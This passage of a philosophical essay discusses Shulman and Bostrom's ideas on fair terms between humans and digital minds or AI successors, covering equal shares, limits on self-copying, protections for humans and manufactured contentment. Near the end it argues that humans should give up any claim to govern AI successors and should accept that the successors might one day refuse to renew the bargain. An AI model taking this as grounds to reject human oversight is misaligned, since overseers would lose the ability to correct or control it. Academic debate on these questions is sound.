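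Giving every individual an equal share could quickly become disastrous for humans. Suppose a fund of $80 trillion pays 8 billion people $10,000 each. If 80 trillion digital minds became entitled to equal shares, everyone would receive about a dollar. A digital mind might be able to live on that, but a human could not. Spending the money where it did the most good would be no better for humans, because in Shulman and Bostrom's example the money that buys a person a day of life would buy a digital mind a year.

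An equal chance to compete would not help much either. If companies kept making digital minds until wages only just covered the cost of running them, human workers could not live on those wages. The opportunities Akram's draft lists, such as access to food, housing, water and health services, are for creatures with bodies. A fair rule for both groups would have to compare what each needs to live and develop, not how much each receives.

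AI successors would have to accept limits on copying themselves, but these would not unfairly single them out if humans would accept the same limits in the same circumstances. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Although most people think that governments should not decide how many children anyone has, governments would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to put down enough money for each child's upbringing or by issuing permits. If people could copy themselves before an election, the law might make each person share one vote with their copies.

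The successors would also have to give up using their majority to rewrite the rules on human property and self-government. Humans would have to give up any claim to govern the successors or to keep their current share of the world's wealth. They would also have to recognise that conscious AI systems have interests of their own, even when this was expensive. Both groups would have to renounce creating minds that suffer terribly, which Shulman and Bostrom think humanity can easily do without.

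Shulman and Bostrom defend special protection for humans by comparing it to the protection that societies already give to expensive minorities, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But societies protect these groups in quite different ways. Rhinos live under the care of rangers and have no say in how their reserves are run. Disabled people are citizens who vote, sue and campaign, and many of them object to being treated as objects of care. Only their position resembles what the right to development requires.

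Such a bargain would still be hard to sustain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest building a large majority of digital minds that are happy and want to uphold human rights and privileges. They acknowledge the objection that this manufactures consent, but reply that a programmer has to give an AI system some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. That reply is reasonable, but the contentment of minds designed by humans would be no better evidence of a fair bargain than the contentment of people whom AI successors had raised to want no control. A more convincing arrangement would let the successors question the terms and propose changes, although humans would then have to accept the risk of the successors one day refusing to renew them.
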